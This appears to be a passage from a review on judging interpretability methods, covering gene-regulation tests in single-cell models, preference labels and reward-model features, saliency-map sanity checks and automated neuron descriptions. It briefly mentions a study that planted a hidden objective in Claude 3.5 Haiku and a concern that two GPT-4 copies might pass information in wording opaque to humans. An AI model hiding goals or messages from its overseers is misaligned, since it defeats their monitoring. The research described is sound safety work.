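Attention's lead of 0.09 in RPE1 shrinks to less than 0.01 among matched genes. Kendiukhov reasonably takes this to mean that attention in RPE1 follows the properties of single genes more closely than correlation does. A comparison of only attention and correlation would not have revealed this. He also tested T cells and neurons, but with only seven silenced genes each, which is too few to support a conclusion.

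As Kendiukhov acknowledges, none of the tests behind these negative results has a positive control, meaning a case in which the model is known to contain regulatory links and the test finds them. Without one, we can't rule out that the tests missed links the model does contain. Nobody has such a control for whole genomes, he points out, and the tests did pick up differences between cell types and between scores. Those findings show that the tests can detect something, but not that they would detect regulation. The networks with planted circuits, described earlier, were built to supply this kind of control.

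### When a correct finding counts as an error

Besides the risk of reading too much into a match, there is a risk of missing real matches because the database is incomplete. How badly this distorts a score depends on the metric.

Suppose a transcription factor has 100 real targets, but the database lists only 20 of them. A method that finds all 100 targets and nothing else has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.2, because the 80 unlisted targets count as errors. Its F1 is 0.33. A method that finds only the 20 listed targets has an F1 of 1, even though it misses 80 real ones.

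The unlisted targets lower AUROC much less. If the perfect method ranks the 100 real targets first, in random order, a listed target outranks all 1,900 genes that aren't targets and, on average, half of the 80 unlisted targets. The AUROC is (1,900 + 40)/1,980, or 0.98.

In practice, the gaps may be far larger. One of the kidney datasets in the Kendiukhov study has 1,930 genes, which form about 3.7 million ordered pairs, and TRRUST lists 51 of them. When he increased the number of cells from 200 to 3,000, the AUROC of scGPT's attention rose from 0.86 to 0.93. But from 200 to 1,000 cells, F1 for the top-ranked pairs fell in all nine runs. The same attention scores seem to improve or deteriorate with more data, depending on the metric. F1 was close to zero throughout, which Kendiukhov attributes to the tiny number of known pairs.

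### Features that match no known pathway

Sparse autoencoders face the same problem on a larger scale. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained one for every layer of both models and obtained 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. For each feature, he took the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested whether they overlapped with any gene set in five databases, including TRRUST, more than expected by chance. For example, if 100 of 2,000 genes belong to a pathway, 20 random genes would include one pathway gene on average, so a feature with eight in its top 20 is almost certainly related to the pathway.

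One feature was most active on CDK1, CDC20 and other genes that cells use when they divide, so it received a label for cell division. Depending on the model and layer, between 29% and 59% of features received at least one label. The overall share was 52% for Geneformer and 31% for scGPT. This doesn't show that Geneformer learned more biology, because the two sets of features came from different cells and from dictionaries of different sizes.

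Kendiukhov found that at least 95% of the features without a label tend to be active alongside labelled ones, which suggests that most of them aren't noise. But he sorted almost all features into only 6 to 12 groups per layer, so nearly any feature would share a group with a labelled one. He accepts that this leaves open whether the unlabelled features mean anything biologically.

He also tested whether the models use some of the labelled features. He set each of 50 well-annotated features in Geneformer's layer 11 to zero and compared the change in the model's output at genes covered by the label with the change at all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36. Part of this effect is built in, because the labels come from the genes on which a feature is most active, and removing a feature directly changes the activations only where it was active. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, which means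 no specific effect, but that test gave every gene the same artificial expression value.

In the sharpest test, Kendiukhov again used silenced genes. He checked whether Geneformer's SAE features responded to the silencing of 100 genes, 48 of them transcription factors listed in TRRUST. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes, but the features that changed matched the factor's known targets for only three of the 48 factors. When he trained new SAEs on a wider range of tissues, five factors had a match, but none of the original three did. This suggests that chance played a large part in which factors matched.

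Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer itself, which has learned which genes work together but very little about which gene controls which. The wider range of tissues makes it less likely that the SAEs' training data caused the result, but it doesn't address gaps in TRRUST, which he lists as a limitation. A feature that responded to a factor's real but unrecorded targets would have counted as a failure, so three out of 48 may understate what the model contains.

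### What a search by label leaves out

Incomplete databases cause more problems when researchers use them to choose which features to study. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) traced the effects of 30 features per layer, chosen for how well they were annotated. The paper acknowledges that its results may not hold for features with weak labels or none.

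To avoid this bias, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, traced all 4,065 features in Geneformer's layer 5 that were active often enough to test. He set each feature to zero and recorded which features changed in layers 6, 11 and 17. He found about 1.4 million connections out of some 56 million possible ones. He used only 20 cells per feature and counted a connection if the effect was large and consistent enough, so some weaker connections may be due to chance.

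The average feature had 343 connections, but 72 features had more than 1,000. Eight of the 20 most connected features, or hubs, had no annotation, including the third largest, which had 1,951 connections. A study that selected features by label would have left out all eight.

This figure is close to the overall rate, although Kendiukhov writes that it "contrasts sharply" with the overall rate of annotation. Of all the features he traced, 46% had no annotation, so a random 20 would include about nine unannotated features. Hubs are no more likely than other features to lack a label. The result supports a more modest conclusion, that labels are of little use for predicting how many connections a feature has, which is still a good reason not to select features by label.

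The labels that features do receive can also mislead. The fifth-largest hub is labeled "Herpes simplex infection", although the experiment did not involve herpes. The label presumably reflects human genes that the database links to such infections, and those genes also have other roles. Counting this hub as explained would overstate how much the labels explain.

### Testing use without a label

Researchers can test what a feature does without knowing its name. In one experiment, Kendiukhov removed features in groups of three, most of them from the same biological pathway, and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects:

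R = |effect of removing A, B and C together| / (|effect of A| + |effect of B| + |effect of C|).

For features from the same pathway, R averaged 0.59. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, and the features' effects do overlap, but backup copies would give an R well above 1, as in the network that computes XOR twice. Each group combined features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so a simpler explanation is that removing the early feature had already disrupted the later ones.

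In another experiment, Kendiukhov took 14 features whose activity rises as immune cells mature, multiplied each feature's activity by five in immature cells, and measured whether Geneformer's output moved towards the pattern typical of mature cells. The three features from layer 17 moved it that way in every cell tested, while the four from layer 11 mostly moved it the other way. The shifts were tiny, at most about 0.003 on a scale based on cosine similarity, and 14 features are too few to establish a rule about layers. Two of the three layer 17 features had no annotation, so a score based on database matches would have given them no credit, although they changed the model's output as consistently as the annotated one.

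## Preference labels as the thing to be explained

Biologists have recorded where thousands of proteins bind, but nobody has a comparable record of what makes one chatbot reply better than another, so developers ask people, called annotators, to choose between two replies. Each choice becomes a preference label. Anthropic's widely used HH-RLHF dataset contains about 160,000 such choices. Researchers use labels like these to check claims about what people prefer and what models learn from those preferences.

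### From choices to scores

A reward model's score for a reply is a single number r, the reward. Developers usually train the model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A has a reward of 3 and B has a reward of 1, the formula predicts that people choose A 88% of the time. Training minimises the sum of −log P over the annotators' choices. Here, an annotator who chose A adds 0.13 to the sum, and one who chose B adds 2.13. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the prediction.

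The formula contains no term for annotators' reasons. If four out of five annotators prefer A, the loss is lowest when A's score is ln 4 (about 1.39) higher than B's, regardless of why they chose A. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that annotators may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but the label reduces all of these to one comparison.

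The developer then trains a language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the labels themselves.

An explanation can be about the labels, the reward model or the finished language model, and the correct explanation may differ for each. Suppose annotators prefer replies with specific facts. Such replies tend to be long, so the reward model learns to give longer replies higher scores. The language model then learns to write bulleted lists, because lists make its replies longer. "People like specific facts" would correctly explain the labels but not the reward model.

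### The highest score an account of the labels can reach

Annotators who see the same pair often choose differently, so even a perfect account of what most people prefer will get some labels wrong. To estimate how many, suppose that each annotator picks the majority's favourite with probability q, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both pick the favourite or both pick the other reply:

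Agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

If agreement is 73%, q is about 0.84, since 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. An explanation that always named the majority's favourite would match only about 84% of individual labels.

The real ceiling could be lower than 84%, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and people split evenly on the other 54%. Two annotators still agree 73% of the time (0.46 + 0.54/2), but the best possible score is also 73%. For any mix of easy and hard pairs that produces 73% agreement, the ceiling lies between 73% and 84%. A score far above the ceiling is a reason to check whether the labels are individual people's choices.

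### Different rules that fit the same labels

An explanation of preference labels can score well and still give the wrong reason for them. Suppose an annotator sees two replies to a question about keeping basil alive indoors and prefers the one that is longer and more detailed. "Longer" and "more detailed" explain this choice equally well, just as several programs can fit the same table of inputs and outputs. Editing the replies so that the longer one is less detailed would make the two rules predict different choices.

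| First reply | Second reply | "Longer" predicts | "More detailed" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words, no specific advice | 60 words, three specific tips | Second | Second |
| 60 words, no specific advice | 20 words, three specific tips | First | Second |
| 40 words, no specific advice | 40 words, three specific tips | No preference | Second |
| 20 words, three specific tips | 60 words, the same three tips | Second | No preference |

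Only the first row resembles an ordinary pair, in which length and detail go together. Suppose they do so in 95% of a dataset's pairs, and annotators follow "more detailed" 84% of the time. "More detailed" then matches 84% of the labels, and "longer" matches 80.6% (0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.16). A researcher who tested only "longer" would see a score close to the ceiling and might stop there. If length and detail went together in every pair, both explanations would match the same labels, and collecting more labels would not help tell them apart.

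*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of reward models by editing replies. A language model first proposes a reason why one reply scored higher than another, such as "it gives a concrete example". The researchers then add the named behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and remove it from the higher-scoring one. If the reason is correct, the first edit should raise the reward and the second should lower it.

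GPT-4o's reasons predicted the preferences of three reward models with 75–79% accuracy, but only 35–38% of the reasons passed both edits. If edits moved the reward up or down at random, about a quarter would pass both. Many of the reasons therefore fitted the reward model's choice even though the choice didn't depend on them. Some may have failed even though the choice did depend on them, because an edit can spoil a reply in other ways.

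Training a smaller model on the results of such edits raised the pass rate to 38–48% and prediction accuracy to 82–92%. Part of this gain may come from the model learning to propose reasons that are easy to edit in and out. The edits show what the reward models respond to, but researchers would need people to label the edited pairs to find out whether people prefer length or detail.

### What annotators preferred in seven datasets

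In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe preference labels without choosing the possible rules in advance. They studied seven datasets and removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

The researchers turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and subtracted one reply's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with only 32 features per dataset and about four active for each pair. The features therefore describe how two replies differ, not the inside of a reward model.

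GPT-5 described each feature after seeing five pairs of replies on which the feature was strongly active. A smaller version of GPT-5 then judged which reply in each of 300 other pairs fitted the description better. Movva and colleagues kept a description only if these judgements correlated with the feature's values more strongly than chance would explain. On average, about 20 of the 32 descriptions passed. The researchers then measured how each feature was related to people's choices, controlling for the difference in length between the replies.

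| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in its chance of winning, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The datasets contradict one another. HH-RLHF annotators preferred replies that refused harmful requests, while users of LMArena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' replies, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of unsafe content. Anyone who claims that a feature tracks "what humans prefer" therefore has to specify which humans and which task.

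People also differ within a dataset. In Community Alignment, replies in paragraphs did much worse overall than replies with bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Some disagreement therefore reflects stable differences between people, and an explanation that accounts for who is choosing can exceed the ceiling for a single rule. In practice, fitting this one preference to each annotator gave only a small gain, raising the AUROC by up to 1.1% after 16 of that person's conversations.

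Movva and colleagues measured how much of the labels their features explained by comparing the features with a reward model trained on the same data. The features predicted choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for the reward model. The researchers report that the features capture 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of what the full embeddings achieve. These are good results for about four active features per pair, but the 67% seems to count all 32 features, including those without a reliable description.

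The reward model also doesn't set an upper limit on how well preference labels can be predicted. Oprea and Bâra report that ten language models all scored below 0.74 on HH-RLHF, and that adding four simple measurements, such as length and toxicity, raised the best score to 0.84. Because a reward model can miss part of what is predictable, "67% of the signal" means 67% of what that model captures.

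### Checking the features against people's reasons

Some annotators for Community Alignment also wrote down why they chose a reply. Movva and colleagues did not use these reasons to find their features, so the reasons could serve as a separate check. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the written reason matched any of the pair's four active features. It found a match 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four features that were not active on the pair.

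The 27-point gap is good evidence that the features describe differences people notice. It is weaker evidence of which differences decide the choice, because a feature is active whenever the two replies differ in that way, whichever reply the person chose. A written reason could match a feature just by mentioning a real difference between the replies. The written reasons may also be wrong, since people often can't say accurately why they chose something, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge.

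The result for sustainability shows how a correct correlation can mislead. Replies that emphasised sustainability lost heavily, but when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that it was usually irrelevant to the question. The annotators' politics are also some evidence against a dislike of sustainability itself, since 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A dislike of sustainability and a dislike of irrelevant material would both fit these labels, but they imply opposite preferences when someone asks how to reduce a household's carbon emissions. The method could easily miss this distinction because it compares the replies without the prompt.

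Another method, Inverse Constitutional AI, prompts a language model to propose principles that explain the labels. For each of five datasets, Movva and colleagues entered ten features from each method into the same regression. Of the 50 features from each method, 34 of their own and 21 from Inverse Constitutional AI significantly predicted choices. Each method identified predictors that the other missed, so neither list fully explained the labels.

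Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure their features cause people's choices. They did test how the labels affect a reward model, by reversing them on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which one reply refused and the other was often unsafe. Training on the changed data raised the reward model's accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing gives 25%, and barely changed its other scores. The refusal feature had therefore identified labels that matter for training, regardless of why people voted as they did.

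### Explaining the reward model

A correct account of the labels can still be wrong about a reward model. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed strikingly, even between models from the same developer. This shows that one reward model can't be treated as a stand-in for another, though the test doesn't isolate the cause, because the models differ in size and underlying language model, and perhaps in training data.

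The models also tended to give low scores to words for certain groups of people, including Jews and Black people. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training against harmful content. If annotators reject hateful replies, and those replies often name the groups they attack, a reward model could learn to penalise the names. The explanation "annotators reject hateful replies" would then be correct for the labels but would not predict how the model scores a harmless mention of the same group.

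Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for such rules inside reward models. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Logan Riggs (2024) studied a model of about seven billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. He examined the 2,000 pairs with the largest differences in reward, estimated which features mattered most, and set those features to zero one at a time.

One feature responded to "I don't know". Removing it raised the reward of one reply from 4.79 to 6.02 but didn't change the reward of the competing reply, where the feature wasn't active. Other features lowered the reward for web addresses. The model also gave a higher reward when Riggs added "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France.

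A reader of the post compared the features for web addresses with the labels. In 1,139 training pairs, only one of the two replies contained "https://", and that reply lost 940 times (83%). The labels therefore support "web addresses are bad", but they also fit "annotators reject useless or invented links". The 199 pairs where the reply with the address won would be a good place to look for a more precise rule in the model.

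Removing features changed rewards substantially, but often not enough to eliminate the differences the features were meant to explain. When Riggs removed the five most important features for web addresses, the reward gap between replies with and without an address remained. He says the features he found are a partial explanation.

Another reader asked whether the autoencoder was necessary, since looking at high-scoring replies might suggest the same rules. Riggs had not tested this, but he replied that features can reveal what else an edit has changed. For example, shortening a reply may also remove its final full stop, which can affect the reward. This is a sensible use of features alongside edits, but it doesn't show whether looking at the replies would suggest the same rules.

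### Contribution and effect

Reward models seem unusually easy to decompose because their last step is a weighted sum. The reward is w·h + b, where h is the vector of final activations, w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. Each attention and MLP layer adds its output to h, so the reward is exactly the sum of one contribution from each layer, one from the input and the constant b.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested whether these contributions predict what happens when a component changes. For about 695 pairs, he patched each component's activation between the preferred and the rejected reply and measured the change in reward. The rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.256 in one reward model and −0.027 in the other, so a component's contribution was not a useful guide to its effect. The sum of the contributions is exact, but it leaves out how later layers react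 when an earlier one changes.

The result comes from a single preprint and concerns whole components, but the same problem could arise with features. A researcher can multiply a feature's direction by w to see how much the feature directly adds to the reward, but needs an intervention to find out how much the reward depends on it.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports an intervention on a model that computes its reward from SAE features. The researchers picked the feature that best matched safety-related text and changed it. Rewards rose clearly on safety-related text and stayed largely the same elsewhere. Much of this selectivity is expected, because a feature in such a model affects the reward only when it is active, and the researchers had chosen one that is active mainly on safety-related text. The experiment confirms that they chose well and that the feature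 can be used to adjust the reward, but it doesn't show that an ordinary reward model computes safety in this way.

An intervention can also move a model away from its labels on purpose. *SteerRM* (2026) describes how to set features for Markdown formatting to zero while a reward model runs, so that it no longer scores replies higher for their formatting. But LMArena's voters favoured headings and lists, so the edited model might judge quality better and predict those voters' labels worse. Anyone who counts this as an improvement is judging the model against a developer's view of what people ought to reward, instead of against the labels.

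### Changing the labels to test the features

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tested features through the training data. They trained reward models with one billion and three billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs related to safety, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on each model's activations. They looked for features whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected replies:

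s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C).

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the feature's total activity on chosen and rejected replies, and C is the average total activity over all features, which keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated how relevant the highest-ranked features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating.

They used these features to find the pairs that should teach safety most strongly. They then reversed the labels on some of those pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows the smaller model's scores after they reversed 5% of the labels.

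| Pairs with reversed labels | Safety | General chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Chosen by difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Chosen by SAE features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing the pairs selected using the features damaged safety most and left chat intact. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest feature scores had a smaller effect. It raised safety from 92.3 to 94.2, while removing random pairs raised it to 93.0.

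This is strong evidence that the features can locate pairs that teach safety. It doesn't show that the original reward model uses the features to compute its scores, because Shi and colleagues changed the training data and never removed a feature from the model. Neither baseline took the text's subject into account. GPT-4o had already classified which features concerned safety, so it might have found similar pairs directly from their text.

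The top-ranked feature shows why the distinction matters. GPT-4o described it as responding to content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its score s is +0.59, so it was more active on the chosen replies, which should be the safer ones in this dataset. The feature may respond to any discussion of harm, including a refusal that explains what is wrong with the request. It could still be very useful for finding safety-related pairs, even if its description is wrong.

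### What the trained language model learned

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023; published at NeurIPS 2024) was an early attempt to explain the last stage, the language model itself. This team is different from the one that planted a hidden objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A learned feedback pattern is a pattern in a model's activations that develops during RLHF and helps the model do well on the task. Marks and colleagues wanted to measure how closely these patterns match the feedback the model received.

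In the first task, the researchers knew the exact formula for the reward. They trained three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward used VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. A text's reward was the sum of its words' ratings, divided by five and limited to the range from −10 to 10. For example, a text whose only rated words are "great" (3.1) and "loved" (2.9) has a reward of 6.0/5, or 1.2.

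Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the five MLP layers that had changed most during training, then trained a probe on the SAEs' outputs. To train the probe, they wrote sets of three sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The target for "great" was the distance between the model's activations for "great" and "okay", and the target for "awful" was the negative of the distance between those for "awful" and "okay". They then compared the probe's predictions with VADER.

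They measured the match with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of word pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

| Model | Kendall correlation with VADER | p-value | Positive words with correct sign, % | Negative words with correct sign, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4 | 92.2 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
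| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4 | 84.2 |

The correlation of 0.093 for Pythia-160m, which Marks and colleagues call high, means the probe ordered about 55% of word pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For the other two models, the result is indistinguishable from chance.

The correlations are also hard to reconcile with the number of signs the probe gets right. If half the words were positive and half negative, getting this many signs right would produce a correlation of about 0.3 or more, even if words of the same sign were ordered randomly. The two measurements may cover different words, or nearly all the words behind the correlations may have had the same sign. In the published sample for GPT-Neo-125m, the probe gets 28 of 30 signs right, far more than a correlation of 0.023 would suggest.

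A mismatch between a probe and VADER also has two possible causes, because VADER is a perfect reference for the reward but not for what the model learned from it. The probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81 in GPT-Neo-125m, although VADER rates it at 2.7. Marks and colleagues use this word to illustrate how a model's learned pattern can diverge from its feedback, but the model may have learned the word's value correctly and the probe misread it.

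### Why the other probes scored almost 100%

Marks and colleagues also used DPO to train models on HH-RLHF and on a dataset that rewards toxic replies. On these tasks their probes scored between 99.8% and 100%. These scores would be far higher than any probe could plausibly reach if the labels had been individual people's choices.

Llama 3 graded entries from HH-RLHF for toxicity, danger and bias, and the researchers generated positive, neutral and negative rewrites based on the grades. They measured the distance between the activations of each positive or negative rewrite and those of the neutral version, then put a minus sign in front of the distance for negative rewrites. The label was the sign of the result, so it only recorded which kind of rewrite it was. The probe had to distinguish positive rewrites from negative ones, and its score used no human choices.

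A model could probably do this before any preference training, since it learns the difference between polite and abusive language from ordinary text. Marks and colleagues don't report how well the same probes do on the models before DPO, so the near-perfect scores can't show that the models learned anything from the preference data.

The two sets of results also differ in almost every other respect.

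| | Film reviews | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Reinforcement learning on a formula | DPO on pairs of replies |
| What the probe reads | Activations at single words | Activations for whole texts |
| What it predicts | A graded value | One of two classes |
| What the score compares it with | People's ratings of words | The type of rewrite |

The results of 0.09 and 100% don't show that human preferences are easier to recover from a model than a known reward. The rate of correct signs on the film task (76–92%) is a fairer comparison because it also involves two classes, but the other differences remain.

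As a further check on the film task, GPT-4 described SAE features and judged which were relevant to writing positive text. Those features were active on 14–20% of the inputs for which the probe predicted strongly positive feedback, while the average feature was active on 4–9%. The paper says the relevant features were two to three times as likely to be active, but its figures give ratios from 2.1 to 4.8.

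Neither version of the ratio shows a connection with positive feedback, because the paper gives no matching figures for negative inputs. A feature that responds to any film review would often be active on both positive and negative inputs. In a related experiment on Pythia-70m, 21 of 50 descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because the text they used consisted of film reviews.

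Finally, the researchers set the features that GPT-4 had picked to zero and measured the average reward of 1,000 new texts. The average fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m and from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m, and stayed at 1.43 in GPT-Neo-125m. Removing features that are active so often might harm a model's writing whatever they stand for. To check this, they would have needed to remove equally active features that GPT-4 had judged irrelevant, but they didn't report doing so.

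## People and language models as judges of explanations

People can judge explanations by rating them or by choosing the better of two. Researchers have often judged explanations of image classifiers just by looking at them. A saliency map, for example, colours each pixel of a picture by how much it mattered to the network's answer. If the network answers "bird", a map that highlights the bird can seem right even when it doesn't depend on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular methods still highlight the bird after the network has lost everything it learned.

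### Maps from a scrambled network

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. After each step they redrew the saliency map for the same picture and compared it with the original. A map that explains what the network learned should change a lot.

In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than guessing on new pictures. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the map can't explain how the correctly trained network recognises digits.

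The table shows what happened when they randomised the weights.

| Method | What it computes | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the answer responds to a tiny change in each pixel | Changed |
| GradCAM | Which regions of the last convolutional layer raise the answer's score | Changed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Roughly, the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Looked similar, but the signs changed |
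| Guided backpropagation, guided GradCAM | A gradient that drops negative values on its way back through the network | Hardly changed |

Guided backpropagation did little better with shuffled labels. Its map changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

### Why the maps looked right

Multiplying the gradients by the input explains the third row. Suppose five pixels have the values 0, 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, and the trained network's gradients there are 2, −1, 3, 1 and −2. The products are 0, 0, 2.7, 0.8 and 0. With random gradients of −1, 2, −2, 3 and 1, the products are 0, 0, −1.8, 2.4 and 0. Both maps highlight the third and fourth pixels because only those aren't black, so a viewer would recognise the digit in both.

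The difference does show in the signs. The maps' rank correlation with the originals stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, but when they kept them, it fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

Guided backpropagation has a related problem with edges. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole picture. Where the picture is uniform, each filter responds the same way, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. At an edge, the responses and gradients differ, so even an untrained network can produce an outline of the bird. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with one layer and suggested that something similar may happen in deeper ones. The maps that failed their tests looked very much like the output of an edge detector, which Casper and colleagues later used as a baseline in their trojan benchmark.

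Viewers couldn't find the fault by judging how good the map looked, because they were comparing it with the picture, and both showed a bird. To notice that the map had nothing to do with the network, they needed a second map from a different network.

### What the randomisation test can settle

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the data, so a method that fails on some pictures may pass on others. Its experiments used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the researchers knew in advance which object a good map should highlight. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these pictures. A likely reason is that when a picture has only one object, a correct map and a meaningless outline cover the same pixels.

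Passing the test is also weak evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to its own maps, finds that they change a lot, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This conclusion is too strong, because a method that coloured pixels at random, using the network's weights as the random seed, would also draw a completely new map whenever the weights changed. The test can identify maps that don't depend on the network, but a map that passes may still be inaccurate.

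### When a language model does the marking

People can look at a few hundred maps, but a language model has too many neurons for them to check a description of each one. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) therefore automates both writing the descriptions and scoring them. One copy of GPT-4 receives excerpts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a description. Another copy receives only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

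Suppose the description is "days of the week" and the text is "closed Sunday and every holiday".

| | closed | Sunday | and | every | holiday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation, a | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Predicted activation, p | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ā and p̄ for the averages, 3.2 and 2, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)² ) = 48 / √(76.8 × 80) ≈ 0.61.

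Predicting 10 instead of 8 for "Sunday" doesn't lower the score, because correlation ignores scale, but missing "holiday" lowers it a lot. If the text had stopped after "every", the same description of the same neuron would have scored a perfect 1. A score therefore depends on the text as well as the description, which helps explain how the high-scoring descriptions that Huang and colleagues tested could match their neurons so poorly.

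OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, acknowledges that most descriptions still scored badly. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the method by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. When Bills and colleagues searched that layer for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe, the average rose to 0.718. But they had chosen those combinations to score well, so the rise doesn't show that GPT-2 uses them.

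There is a more demanding score. Researchers can replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and see how far the model's output shifts, compared with the shift from using the neuron's average activation:

Ablation score = 1 − (shift with predicted activations / shift with average activation).

If the shifts are 0.02 and 0.10, the score is 0.8. This score tests whether the description captures the part of the neuron's activity that affects the output. Calculating it takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute. OpenAI acknowledges that the descriptions cover only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does to the rest of the network, and that even a high-scoring description may fail on unfamiliar text.

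Bills and colleagues worried that one copy of GPT-4 might learn to pass information to the other in wording that means nothing to a human reader, so they also asked people which descriptions they preferred. People preferred the descriptions with higher scores. Preference is a sensible measure here because the question was whether people find the descriptions meaningful.

Researchers can check a description method more directly by building functions whose correct descriptions they already know. Atkinson and Feucht report such a test of SASC, another method that uses a language model. Its developers built functions that respond to text according to how close it is to a known phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". SASC recovered 88% of the phrases. This fell to about 67% when the developers added a lot of noise or restricted the text it could search. Atkinson and Feucht suspect these figures are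 too high, because the searched text came from the same dataset as the phrases.

Correlation scores remain in use. *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026) explains reward models made up of several specialised subnetworks. It correlates each subnetwork's signal with a language model's judgement of whether an example fits the subnetwork's description, using held-out examples to guard against descriptions that fit only the examples they came from. It treats this correlation as a direct measure of interpretability, and treats how well each subnetwork decides on its own top-ranked examples as an indirect one. For a claim about how the reward model makes its decisions, the subnetwork's performance should be the direct measure and the correlation the indirect one.

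### The same scores for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this kind of scoring the way Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they made versions with random weights, one of which kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input). They also used Pythia's weights from before training. They trained sparse autoencoders on every version and used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 features from each autoencoder.

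Their main score came from a test called fuzzing. Llama reads a feature's description and some excerpts with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In the largest model they tested, the AUROC curves for the trained and random networks overlapped.

A control shows that the scoring itself wasn't broken. When Heap and colleagues ran the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

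The control also suggests why random networks do so well. In an ordinary random network, "the" always enters as the same vector, and the random layers turn it into another vector that still differs from those of other words. An autoencoder can find a feature for it, and "activates on the word 'the'" is then a correct description. More generally, if an input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with most of z equal to zero, then multiplying by random weights W gives WDz, which is still a sum of a few directions. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. Another is that random networks make their inputs sparser. The researchers found some support for both in toy experiments.

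So the descriptions of random networks may well be true, but a high average score is not evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned.

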